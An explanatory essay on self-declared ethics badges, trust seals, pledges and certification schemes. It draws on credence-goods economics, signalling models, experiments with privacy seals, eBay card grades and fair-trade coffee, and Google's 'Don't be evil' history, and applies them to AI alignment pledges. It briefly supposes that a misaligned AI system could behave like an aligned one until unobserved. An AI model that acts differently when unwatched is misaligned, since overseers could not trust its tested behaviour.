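# Self-declared ethics badges and trust marks in technology markets, and their lessons for AI alignment pledges

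## What ethical labels claim and who checks them

An ethical label is a word, symbol or public promise that a company uses to present itself or something it sells as meeting a standard of good conduct. A company can adopt some labels without anyone's permission, such as a motto like Google's "Don't be evil". By contrast, a paper mill must pass an outside inspection before it can use the tree logo of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets rules for responsible forestry, and it can lose the logo if it fails a later inspection.

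Technology companies have used nearly every kind of label between those two. They have signed pledges, borrowed the wording of fair trade, bought privacy seals for their websites and filled in the data-handling summaries that app stores display. AI developers have also made safety promises, including the White House accord of September 2026.

A self-declared label is a public claim of ethical quality that a firm makes about itself without an outside check. A trust mark is a word, seal or symbol meant to show that a firm or product meets a standard buyers cannot check themselves. A label can be both, since a company can draw its own leaf or shield and put it on the box. *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has made this harder in the EU. Since 27 September 2026, it has required any mark that advertises environmental or social merit to be backed by a public authority or a certification scheme.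 Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, lists Fairtrade, B Corp and the FSC among the marks they cover.

### Why buyers cannot see for themselves

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge only after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them.

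The term covers two different situations. A driver whose car starts again after a repair knows that it starts, but not whether it needed the new part. Someone who buys dolphin-friendly tuna knows what she wants but never learns whether she got it, because the tuna tastes the same either way. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a paper on such markets, calls products "label credence goods" if their hidden attributes stay hidden after consumption.

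As with the tuna, buyers cannot check nearly all ethical qualities for themselves, even after using the product. The user of a messaging app cannot see whether the company sells her contact list, and any spam she later receives could have come from anywhere. Two identical phones can come from factories that treat their workers very differently.

The same is true of AI alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. A well-aligned assistant and a badly aligned one might give the same answers for months. They would behave differently only in a situation that has not yet arisen or that nobody observes.

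An AI developer may not know whether its own system is aligned, so an honest company could declare its model aligned and be wrong. Dulleck and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because its seller is an expert who knows what he provided, as a mechanic knows whether he changed the filter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a set of proposals for managing AI programs that act on a user's behalf, says certificates should therefore contain only claims that current science can establish. It adds that it may be hard to put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

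The more familiar worry is still that suppliers are dishonest, or at least selectively honest. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden quality affects AI markets, notes that suppliers can advertise the benchmarks (standard tests) on which their systems do well and under-report the safety risks. Buyers seem to trust suppliers' claims less as a result. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) quotes Cathy Wessells, who observes that for credence goods, consumers generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. Whether the third party deserves that trust depends on how the labelling scheme is set up.

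### Four questions for any label

Four questions bring out most of those arrangements. Who wrote the standard? Who checks it? Who pays the checker? What happens after a breach?

Who writes the standard matters because a firm that writes its own can set requirements it already meets. A seal's appearance is a poor guide to how well its claims are checked. Citing the European Commission, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, reports in *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* that 230 ecolabels are available in the EU and that almost half have very weak verification or none.

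Laboratory evidence gives some support for asking about breaches. Dulleck and colleagues had 936 participants trade a credence good, and varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to deliver a quality sufficient for the buyer's need. Under verifiability, buyers could see which quality they had received, so sellers could not charge for a better one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among sellers. Theory predicted that either liability or verifiability would be enough for efficient trade, but in the experiment liability had a crucial effect and verifiability a minor one at best. Reputation had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make trade more efficient, because sellers often delivered insufficient quality.

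That result may not fully apply to ethics badges. The experimental market resembled car repair, where the buyer at least learns whether the problem has gone away. The experiment also made it impossible for sellers under liability to deliver too little, which no court can do. Still, it gives reason to doubt that showing buyers more will do much if what they see has no consequences.

The EU's legal definition of a certification scheme addresses three of the four questions. The scheme's owner must develop the requirements in consultation with experts and stakeholders. A competent third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, must monitor compliance. The scheme must provide for suspending or withdrawing the label from a trader who breaks the rules. It must also be open on fair terms to every trader able to comply. The definition does not specify who pays the monitor.

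Payment matters because it can lead to capture, which can be public or private. Regulatory capture, the public form, happens when a rule-maker starts to favour the interests of the firms it oversees. The cause may be lobbying, the jobs officials hope to get later, or simply that only the firms understand the subject.

Certifier capture occurs when a private certifier favours the firms that pay it. It happens because a strict certifier can lose customers to a lenient one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists capture as one way future certifiers of AI agents could fail, and cites the privacy-seal company TRUSTe as a notable case of certification gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, has an appendix on the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives to them.

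The table gives the usual answers for seven kinds of label. Individual cases vary, pledges most of all.

| Label | Who wrote the standard | Who checks | Who pays the checker | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motto | The firm, if there is a standard at all | Nobody | No checker to pay | Bad press |
| Signed pledge | The signatories, often with a government or trade body | Usually nobody | Usually no checker to pay | Bad press, sometimes expulsion |
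| Own-brand ethical wording | The firm | The firm | The firm | New wording; perhaps a lawsuit if the old was false |
| Self-reported label | An outside body, such as an app store | The firm | The firm | Correction or removal, if anyone finds out |
| Paid seal | The seller of the seal | The seller of the seal | The firm | Loss of the seal, and of the seller's fee |
| Accredited certificate | The owner of the scheme | A certifier that another body has vetted | Usually the firm | Suspension or withdrawal |
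| Government mark | A public authority | The authority or a body it appoints | The firm, the public or both | Withdrawal, possibly legal penalties |

The self-reported label is probably the easiest to misread. An outside body designs the form, so the result looks like that body's finding, even though the firm supplied every answer. The firm being assessed often pays for an accredited certificate, just as it does for a paid seal, but with the certificate, another body checks the assessor.

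### First, second and third parties

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) publish jointly, provides the standard vocabulary for checking. In a first-party assessment, the firm examines itself or its own product. An internal audit by an outside consultant still counts as first-party if the consultant acts for the firm and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in what it assesses, as a large customer does when it inspects a supplier. The glossary also puts consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators in this category because they represent users. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

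A first party's statement that the requirements are met is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. The glossary has no term for a second party's statement. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC note that none of these statements is a legal guarantee on its own.

The glossary also defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the result, including freedom from conflicts of interest. Much of the argument over paid certifiers depends on this distinction, because a certifier funded by its clients' fees can be fully independent of each client and still have a reason to pass them.

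Environmental labelling has the most developed rules for distinguishing self-made claims from third-party ones. ISO 14021, whose third edition is ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), governs self-declared environmental claims, such as "recyclable" or "compostable" on a package. Manufacturers, importers, retailers or anyone else likely to benefit may make these claims. No third party has to certify them, so each firm can judge for itself whether it meets the standard's common requirements. The standard describes how to assess each of a long list of claims, and since June 2026 it has required every claim to belong to a documented programme, with stricter rules on the evidence the firm must keep.

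ISO published the companion standard for ecolabels, ISO 14024, in May 2026. Under this standard, a third party runs the programme, compares products within a category across their whole life cycle, and licenses the label to those that qualify. The final proof, which ISO circulated in March 2026, requires criteria stricter than the law, so that only the best products on the market can meet them. It also requires programmes to show that their funding creates no conflict of interest, but it accepts licence fees based on the turnover of the licensed products. A programme that charges such fees earns more when its licensees sell more, which is at least in tension with the demand for impartiality.

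Older writing calls ecolabels "Type I" and self-declared claims "Type II". The American standards body ANSI still used both names in its *ISO 14021:2026, Self-declared Environmental Claims*, though the proof of the ecolabel standard marks "Type I" as deprecated.

Both standards are partly a response to greenwashing, which means making misleading, though not necessarily false, claims of environmental merit. A 2025 draft of the ecolabel standard counted irrelevant statements as greenwashing, as well as unsubstantiated ones. EU lawmakers now treat advertising irrelevant benefits as potentially misleading, and give the example of bottled water sold as gluten-free. "Ethics washing" and "safety washing" are the same practice applied to claims about ethics and safety. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) reports that the European Commission, when it proposed the directive,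 cited studies finding that more than half of companies' green claims were vague or misleading and 40% had no support.

### Claims about the present and promises about the future

"We do not sell your data" and "we will never sell your data" fail in different ways, though they look like weaker and stronger versions of one statement. The first describes the present and fails by being false. The evidence is already in the firm's contracts and server logs when it makes the claim, and a competent inspector with access could find it.

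The second is a pledge, a public promise about future conduct. Its author may make it sincerely and still break it four years later, after a change of owner, a bad year, or the discovery that competitors promised nothing. On the day of signing, an inspector can check for a budget, a deadline and a responsible manager, but someone has to keep checking afterwards whether the pledge is kept. Certifiers also repeat their inspections, because claims about the present go out of date, but a certificate describes something that was true when it was inspected.

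ISO/IEC mark the same boundary with two terms. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is truthful, while validation confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. EU lawmakers also wrote a separate test for environmental promises. A company that advertises its future environmental performance needs a public and realistic implementation plan with measurable, time-bound targets and other elements, such as the resources to meet them. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Pledges on other subjects, such as wages or AI safety, fall under the EU's general rules on misleading practices.

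Many mottos are neither claims nor pledges. "Don't be evil" is an instruction, and nobody could say precisely what would make it false or when a company had broken it.

An AI developer makes a claim when it publishes the results of tests it ran last month, and a pledge when it promises to hold back any model above a certain level of danger. "This model is aligned" is harder to classify because it is worded as a claim about the present, but much of it concerns how the model will act in situations it has not yet encountered. An assessor could verify how the model behaved in the tests, but could at most validate what the statement implies about future behavior.

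## When a label tells buyers anything

Buyers can rarely do an assessor's work themselves, so they have to decide how far to believe the label. Economists have three standard models of this problem, none of which was originally about ethics.

In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), George Akerlof took used cars as his main example. Suppose half the cars on sale are good and worth $10,000, half are bad and worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer will pay about $7,000 for a car picked at random. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the share of bad cars rises and buyers lower their offers. The trade in good cars can vanish even though plenty of people would have paid $10,000 for one. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) applies the same logic to ethical goods. A firm that treats its suppliers well has higher costs, and if shoppers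 cannot tell it from a firm that does not, the lower-cost firm drives it out. The better firm can advertise what it does, but its rivals can copy the advertisement for nothing.

Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) showed how people can credibly signal a quality that others cannot observe. Employers can see an applicant's diploma but not their ability. If studying is harder for less able people, there is a level of education that only the able find worth getting, and employers can infer ability from it even if the courses taught nothing useful. A costly signal is a claim or act that is worthwhile for a firm that has the quality but not for one that lacks it. The name is slightly misleading, because a signal that is equally costly for everyone does not help.

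Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), analysed messages that take no money or effort to send. If sender and receiver want the same thing, the receiver can believe plain statements. If the sender would like the receiver to overestimate, the receiver can believe only broad categories such as "low" and "high", and the further their interests diverge, the fewer categories are possible. In their worked example, the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. Once that amount reaches a quarter, even two categories are impossible and the receiver ignores every message. For a firm with an ethical product to sell, the gap is usually much larger, because the firm wants buyers to think highly of it whatever the truth. Such messages can still be informative when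 a lie would hurt the sender. For example, a shop may warn customers that a tent is only for summer use because it doesn't want returns.

### The test of an informative label

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 firms, 700 are sound, meaning that they have the quality the label claims, and 300 are not. Buyers know the proportions but cannot tell the firms apart, so they are 70% confident that any given firm is sound. Displaying the label is worth 10 units of money to any firm. This is a simplification, because in a real market the label's worth depends on what buyers make of it.

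If the label is free and nobody checks it, all 1,000 firms display it, so a buyer who sees it learns nothing and her confidence stays at 70%. This is cheap talk, a claim that costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false.

When can a label do better? Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives the answer from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence:

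P(sound | label) = P(label | sound) × P(sound) ÷ [P(label | sound) × P(sound) + P(label | unsound) × P(unsound)]

P(label | sound) is the share of sound firms that carry the label. The part before the division sign represents the sound firms with the label, and the part in square brackets represents all firms with it. The label raises confidence only if the result is higher than P(sound), where the buyer started. Dividing both sides of that inequality by P(sound) gives

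P(label | sound) > P(label | sound) × P(sound) + P(label | unsound) × P(unsound)

The right-hand side is just the share of all firms that carry the label. Since P(sound) and P(unsound) add up to 1, subtracting the first term on the right from both sides leaves a factor of P(unsound) on each side, which cancels:

P(label | sound) > P(label | unsound)

A label helps buyers identify sound firms only if sound firms carry it more often than unsound firms do. Even a standard that looks strict on paper can fail this test.

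Suppose 700 of 1,000 firms are sound, and 90% of the sound firms and 20% of the unsound ones get the label. Then 630 sound and 60 unsound firms have it, so a buyer who sees the label should raise her confidence that a firm is sound from 70% to about 91%. If instead 30% of the sound firms and 60% of the unsound ones get it, 210 of the 390 labelled firms are sound, and she should lower her confidence to about 54%.

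| Who gets the label | Sound firms with it | Unsound firms with it | Share of labelled firms that are sound | Share of unlabelled firms that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 700 | 300 | 70% | No such firms |
| 90% of sound, 20% of unsound | 630 | 60 | 91% | 23% |
| 30% of sound, 60% of unsound | 210 | 180 | 54% | 80% |

An informative label also changes how buyers see the firms without it. In the second case, 70 sound firms have no label, perhaps because they are too small to bother with the paperwork, and buyers will reasonably assume they are unsound. In the third case, buyers would do better to look for firms without the label.

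The result also depends on how many of the firms are sound. If only 100 of the 1,000 were, and the label still went to 90% of sound firms and 20% of unsound ones, then 90 sound firms and 180 unsound ones would have it, and buyers who trusted the label would be right about only a third of the firms carrying it.

In Spence's model, the favourable case can arise when meeting the standard costs unsound firms more than sound ones. Suppose the label is worth 10 to any firm. Meeting the standard costs a sound firm 4, because it already keeps the records that inspectors want to see, and costs an unsound firm 15. The sound firm would gain 6 by getting the label and the unsound firm would lose 5, so only sound firms would apply. In practice inspectors make mistakes and firms' costs vary, so a good scheme might end up with 90% of sound firms and 20% of unsound ones holding the label, instead of 100%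 and zero. A flat fee would not separate the two groups, because every firm would buy the label at a fee of 8 and none would at 12.

The unfavourable case is adverse selection, in which firms with more to hide seek a label more often than sound firms do. The usual cause is that the label is worth more to some firms than to others, contrary to the assumption that it is worth 10 to everyone. A famous and trusted firm gains little from a seal, while an unknown or dubious one may gain a lot, so dubious firms will be the first to apply if the checking is lax. Edelman found this pattern among websites with the TRUSTe privacy seal, which were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

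### What stops a false claim

Suppose the label is free again, but falsely claiming it can bring a penalty. An unsound firm gains 10 by lying. If it cares only about money and treats a 5% chance of losing 200 as equivalent to losing 10, it will refrain from lying only when

chance of detection × penalty > 10

If a false label earns a seller 10 and has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed 200, or 20 times the gain, to make the lie unprofitable. With a 1% chance, it has to exceed 1,000. The penalty can include refunds and lost customers as well as fines.

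False ethical claims usually have a small chance of being detected, because detection depends on someone other than the buyer, such as a journalist, a regulator, a rival or a disgruntled employee. A higher penalty can make up for this, but only up to the amount the firm has to lose. If a label earns a firm 10 and the firm has assets of 50, it will lie unless the chance of detection is above 20%. Very heavy penalties can also deter honest firms if the checker makes mistakes. With a penalty of 250 and a 4% risk of wrongful punishment, an honest firm expects to lose 10, which cancels out what it earns from the label.

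An enforced penalty works as a costly signal even though an honest firm may never pay it. Making the claim costs a sound firm almost nothing but costs an unsound one an expected 10 or more, and Spence's model requires such a difference. This fits a laboratory experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, in which making sellers liable increased trade far more than letting buyers see what they had received.

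### What keeps a pledge

A firm that makes a pledge enjoys the benefit of being believed straight away, and then has to decide over and over whether to keep its word. If it thinks only of money, it will do so as long as

gain from breaking the pledge < chance that others find out × loss if they do

Suppose a firm has promised never to sell its customers' data. It would lose 100 if customers learned of a sale, and there is an even chance that they would, so it can expect to lose 50 by breaking the promise. It will turn down a data broker who offers 30 and accept one who offers 80, even if its managers are equally sincere in both cases.

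The promise therefore becomes less reliable as the gain from breaking it grows, unless the expected loss grows too. A firm that has kept its word for ten years, when breaking it would have earned 5 or 10, has given little evidence of what it will do when breaking it would earn 80. Some firms keep promises at a loss, out of conviction or because their staff would otherwise quit. These motives can be counted as losses on the right-hand side of the inequality, but they too have limits.

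Much of what a firm loses by breaking a pledge is future income. *Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2006), an experiment with online auctions, starts from two classic arguments about this. Klein and Leffler (1981) argued that a high price gives a seller of good products a steady income, which it would forfeit by cheating. Shapiro (1983) argued that sellers keep up their quality because a good reputation lets them charge more later. If being trusted earns a firm 10 a year indefinitely, and the firm discounts future income by 10% a year, that income is worth 100 today. If the firm expects to close in two years, the figure is about 17. Pledges are therefore least reliable when a firm is close to failing.

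Moores describes such a case in *Do Consumers Understand the Role of Privacy Seals in E-Commerce?* (2005). When the online retailer Toysmart.com went bankrupt, it tried to sell its customer database, and TRUSTe challenged the sale. Several other sites, including Amazon and eBay, later added an exception to their privacy statements that allowed them to sell customer data if all or part of the business was sold, the situation in which their promise would be hardest to keep.

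Reputation also works only if the people who were cheated find out. Nelson (1970) argued that expensive advertising can signal quality, because only a firm whose customers come back will recover the money. But as Jin and Kato note, this assumes that customers learn the true quality after they buy. Coffee drinkers can taste whether the coffee is good but not whether the firm kept its promise to the farmers, so they may well come back to a firm that broke it.

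### Why worthless labels survive

Edelman raises an objection to his own theory. If a label is uninformative, buyers should eventually realize this and ignore it. Firms would then stop paying for it, and it would disappear. He answers that trust seals had already existed for years and showed no sign of disappearing.

One of Edelman's explanations is that some buyers are naive and keep trusting a worthless seal. They don't need to be a majority. If the seal would be worth 10 to a firm when every buyer trusts it, it is worth about 2 when one in five does, so the firm will still pay a fee of 1. He also points out that firms can test the seal's effect by showing it to some visitors at random and comparing sales.

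His other explanation is that buyers learn slowly. If they judge a seal by the firms that carried it in the past, a respectable first group of members gives it a good reputation that worse firms can then exploit. The quality of the members should fall over time, and buyers' trust should fall later. Buyers are likely to learn most slowly about credence goods.

Vague wording, such as "Don't be evil", also protects a label because it is hard to prove false. If a vague claim has a one in a thousand chance of being proven false, the penalty must exceed 10,000 to deter a lie worth 10. A firm that chooses its own words therefore has a reason to prefer ones that sound good and commit it to nothing. An honest firm can instead make a claim specific enough to check, which a dishonest rival will be less willing to copy.

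### Self-awarded grades on eBay

Experiments on labels can measure how much a label is worth to the seller (the 10 in the example) or whether sound sellers use it more than unsound ones. Most have measured only how much the label is worth. Jin and Kato measured both, using baseball cards.

A sports card's value depends heavily on its condition, which professional graders score on a scale up to 10. Grading cost at most $20 a card, but many eBay sellers skipped it and stated their own grade. From April to December 2001, Jin and Kato followed 1,124 auctions of five cards showing star players. The card was ungraded in 372 of these, and in 148 of those the seller claimed a 9 or a 10. The claims of 10 were hardly credible, because anyone confident of owning a real 10 would have paid for grading. A Ken Griffey Jr. card that a professional had graded 10 sold for an average of $1,450 in May 2001,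 while an ungraded one whose seller called it a 10 sold for $94.26.

Buyers still paid more for cards with high claimed grades. After adjusting for card type, seller rating and auction details, Jin and Kato found that ungraded cards with a claimed 9 sold for 33% more than those with lower claims, and cards with a claimed 10 for 51% more.

They then bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from the sellers making the boldest claims and the rest from sellers making modest claims or none. They sent the 96 that arrived in time to a professional grader. The genuine cards averaged 7.30 in the bold group and 7.37 in the other. Eleven purchases were fraudulent because the card was counterfeit or never came, and nine of those were from the bold group. So bold claims were no evidence that a card was better, but they were some evidence that the seller was dishonest, although eleven frauds is a small number.

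Jin and Kato checked whether buyers were gambling sensibly on the small chance of getting a real 10 cheaply. They worked out the market value of the cards they had received and found that, on average, it was not significantly higher for those with bold claims, so they concluded that some buyers were simply naive. They also noticed that the prices could mislead newcomers, because someone who knows a little economics and sees that cards with high claims fetch high prices might well conclude that the claims are usually true.

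Sellers with a good record mostly avoided bold claims, probably because they had future sales to protect. Those who claimed a 9 or a 10 had average net ratings (satisfied trading partners minus dissatisfied ones) of around 300, compared with 700 to 2,000 for the others. But a good record could be faked. One seller completed seven auctions honestly, waited more than three weeks until eBay had deleted the details of those sales, then committed fraud in 25 of the next 27 auctions within a week and abandoned the account. Opening a new account was free, so bad feedback was hardly a penalty.

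A real track record seems to earn less than these free claims did. For *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more under the established name. The two premiums are only roughly comparable, since one is for postcards and the other for baseball cards, but a newcomer looking for a quick profit would have had little reason to build up a reputation first.

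New sellers on eBay had at least one alternative that cost them money, which was to donate to charity. *Charity as a substitute for reputation* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2011) compared otherwise matched listings with and without a donation. Buyers responded well to the donations, and most of the benefit went to sellers without a long history on the site, as one would expect if buyers took a donation as a sign of a reliable seller.

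It is unclear how well the baseball-card result applies to ethical labels. Online auctions were fairly new in 2001, and buyers may have become warier since. But anyone who doubted a card could have it graded for $20 or less, and no such service exists for someone who doubts that a company respects her privacy.

### Seals on shopping sites

The largest experiment on seals took place at 493 online retailers that a seal company had already certified. The company had shown its seal to about half of the visitors, chosen at random. Özpolat (2011), in *Two Essays on Trust in Supply Chain Management*, analysed the company's records of 288,169 shopping carts. Shoppers completed 25.1% of carts when the seal was showing and 23.3% when it was not, a difference of about one extra sale for every 57 carts.

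After adjusting for the retailer's size and other factors, Özpolat finds that the seal raises the odds of a sale by 15.5%, and he estimates from this that it raises a typical shop's revenue by about 11%. The raw percentages suggest a smaller effect, with just under 8% more completed purchases. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing*, published by Özpolat and colleagues in 2013, reports a second experiment covering 9,098 shopping sessions at a single retailer. The seal again made a purchase more likely.

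The seal had the largest effect for small retailers and for customers who were new to a shop. Özpolat and Jank report the same pattern in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, and add that displaying more than two seals can reduce sales. The evidence for this last point is weaker in the 2011 data, because the company randomised only its own seal. Retailers had chosen how many others to display, and a shop that feels it needs many seals may be putting customers off in other ways.

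These results show that a seal can be worth paying for, but they cannot show whether it was informative, because each shop was equally honest whether the seal was on or off. The extra sales went to small and unfamiliar shops, which have the strongest reason to buy a seal whether or not they deserve it.

Kai-Lung Hui, Hock Hai Teo and Sang-Yong Tom Lee (2007) worked with a firm in Singapore to test whether visitors to its website would disclose personal information. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), it was the first test of privacy assurances outside a laboratory. More people disclosed their details when the site had a privacy statement, in which the firm described its own practices, but adding a privacy seal did not increase disclosure. Offering money increased disclosure, and asking for more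 information reduced it.

Peterson, Meinert and colleagues (2007), in *Consumer trust*, similarly thought that small businesses could gain more trust from a strong privacy policy of their own than from paying for a seal. In both studies, the firm's own unchecked statements did at least as well as an outsider's mark. This counts against the view that buyers reward independent checking, though a court or a journalist can at least hold a firm to a detailed policy.

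Part of the explanation may be that people don't know what seals mean. Moores showed 143 students three genuine seals and a fake, "Web Shield", that he had made from Microsoft clip art. TRUSTe's seal was recognised by 42% and that of its competitor BBBOnLine by 29%. More students said they recognised the fake (15%) than recognised the third genuine seal, WebTrust. Most knew that seals were meant to increase trust, but many were unsure whether a third party was involved or whether a site had to say how it used customers' data.

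Moores goes too far in concluding that any official-looking picture has an equal chance of persuading customers. Nearly three times as many students recognised TRUSTe as recognised the fake, and WebTrust did badly at least partly because only about 40 sites had it. But the confusion does seem real. *Signals of Trustworthiness in E-Commerce*, another study of consumers, found that people poorly recalled the seals they had just seen on a site and largely misunderstood what the seals guaranteed.

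### Fair trade labels in shops

Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which more than 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar extra. People like to give answers that make them look good, so the three researchers studied the question in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009.

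The experiment used two coffees sold loose from bins, a French Roast and a cheaper blend, both certified fair trade. Each store's bins carried a small fair trade label for four weeks and a placebo label for another four. The placebo was the same size and colour but showed only the supplier's brand name. Half the stores began with the real label and half with the placebo. The fair trade label increased combined sales of the two coffees by about 10%, with sales of the French Roast rising about 8% and the blend 13%. Since the placebo was also new and colourful, the increase was not just due to shoppers noticing a new label.

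In a second experiment, the researchers raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, or 8 to 9%, and told shoppers on the label that the higher price supported fair trade. Sales of the French Roast stayed about the same. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by more than 30%, and many of its buyers apparently switched to the only other coffee still at the old price. In the chain's ordinary sales data, a 1% price increase reduced sales of each bulk coffee by about 4%, so the blend's loss was roughly normal for a price increase of this size, while the French Roast did much better than usual. But the estimate for the French Roast is imprecise and is also compatible with a moderate fall.

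Hainmueller and Hiscox found a similar split among clothes shoppers in an experiment at 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labour standards increased sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% and had no discernible effect on cheaper items.

These effects are respectable but much smaller than the surveys suggest. If three-quarters of coffee buyers would really pay 50 cents extra for fair trade, a label that cost them nothing should have raised sales by far more than 10%, even if some shoppers didn't notice the two-inch sticker. Surveys may be most misleading about price-sensitive shoppers, who willingly support a cause but stop when doing so costs them a dollar.

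The coffee experiment was not designed to test whether shoppers cared that an independent body backed the label. They might have responded just as well to a green sticker with the store's own promise on it. If so, any firm could get the 10% by making the claim, whether or not it was true.

### What people say about labels on AI

Coffee drinkers claimed to care more than their purchases showed, but privacy seals influenced web shoppers more than people's answers suggested. Fewer than a third of the students in Moores's study said they would trust only sites with a seal, and the surveys and laboratory studies that Özpolat reviewed disagreed about whether seals had any effect. Yet in his data real shoppers bought more when they saw a seal, even though they could not explain it. Because surveys about labels can err in either direction, there is no simple way to correct them.

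Early research on AI trust labels relies on what people say. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. In the survey, certification labels increased people's stated trust in AI systems and their stated willingness to use them, especially where the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but would be less able to reassure them about how well a system performed.

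The choice of word on the label may matter little. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" made no significant difference to people's attitudes or acceptance, except that people who saw "trustworthy" were more likely to think the AI cared about their wellbeing. They conclude that developers would lose nothing by using "reliable", the more modest word. The study compared two favourable words, so it doesn't show how either would do against no label. The exception is still a little worrying, because "trustworthy" could mislead users about what the product is without making it more appealing.

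People also disagree about who should award such labels. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling, liked the idea of a central body, and one said it was needed to stop everyone from inventing their own label. Another suggested leaving certification to the users of the labelling system, and another view was that getting the result right mattered most. One interviewee said that as a user of AI "of course I have the least trust", which would mean that end users have the most to gain from a good label. There was concern, though, that technical scores would overwhelm or bore them.

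## What mottos and signed pledges changed inside firms

Employees also read their company's mottos and pledges, and they can see things that customers can't, such as which contracts their managers are negotiating. If a motto or pledge changes how a firm behaves, it may do so mainly through its employees. Google's "Don't be evil" is probably the best-documented example.

### "Don't be evil"

Paul Buchheit, Google's 23rd employee and the creator of Gmail, suggested the phrase "Don't be evil" at a meeting about company values in 2000, according to *Paul Buchheit* (Livingston, 2008), although Quartz dates it to 2001. When Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, its *Founders' IPO Letter* used the phrase as a heading and told investors that doing good would serve them better in the long run, "even if we forgo some short term gains". The same passage said that nobody could pay to be included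 in Google's search results and that Google clearly labeled its advertisements, two claims that an outsider could have tested.

The letter also explains that shares held by the founders and other early owners would carry ten votes each, and the new shares one. After the sale, the two founders and the chief executive would have 37.6% of the votes, and all the executives and directors together 61.4%. The founders presented this as a way to protect Google's values from investors who wanted quick profits. It also meant that if the managers lost interest in those values, outside shareholders could not force them to change.

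Google put the motto in its staff code of conduct. An older version opens with the words "Our informal corporate motto", and in it Google describes the most important audience as the one "within our own walls".

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which wrote its own code of conduct. Fortune (2015) reported that the new code included an instruction to "do the right thing" but left out the motto. Google's own code still applied to its staff and still contained the motto, as The Next Web pointed out at the time. Under Alphabet's *Code of Conduct*, people who work for a subsidiary must still follow that subsidiary's code if it has one.

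The change that people remember came in 2018, when Google rewrote the preface to its code of conduct some time between 21 April and 4 May. The old preface began with the motto and explained that not being evil meant giving users unbiased access to information, following the law, acting honourably and treating co-workers with respect. The new one refers only to "Google's values". Search Engine Journal counted the word "evil" four times in the old code and once in the new one.

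Google kept the motto in the last line of the code, though many people have since claimed that the company deleted it. The version updated on 17 January 2024 still ended with an instruction to staff not to be evil and to "speak up" if they see something that isn't right. The phrase had never been precise, however, and Google's edit removed the code's only explanation of it.

Buchheit told Kuria (2017), in *Paul Buchheit on Lessons Learned from Investing in 200+ Startups*, that Google had "done about as well as an organization of their size can do" in living up to his phrase, and cited its cooperation with the Chinese government as a debatable case.

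### Staff use the motto against the company

In early 2018 Google employees learned that their company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone video. They wrote a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 people had signed it, including dozens of senior engineers. The motto gave employees an answer if managers argued that Microsoft and Amazon did similar work. In passages quoted by Common Dreams (2018), the employees wrote that Google's history, its reach and "its motto 'Don't Be Evil'" set it apart, so the conduct of other companies was no excuse.

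About a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Fortune (2018), and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google edited its code of conduct about a month after the letter but declined to tell Quartz why, so any connection between the letter and the edit is only a guess.

The staff had also asked for a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". What they got, in June 2018, was narrower. Google published seven principles for its work on AI, described them as "concrete standards", and added a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

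- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that breaches international norms
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with generally accepted principles of human rights and international law

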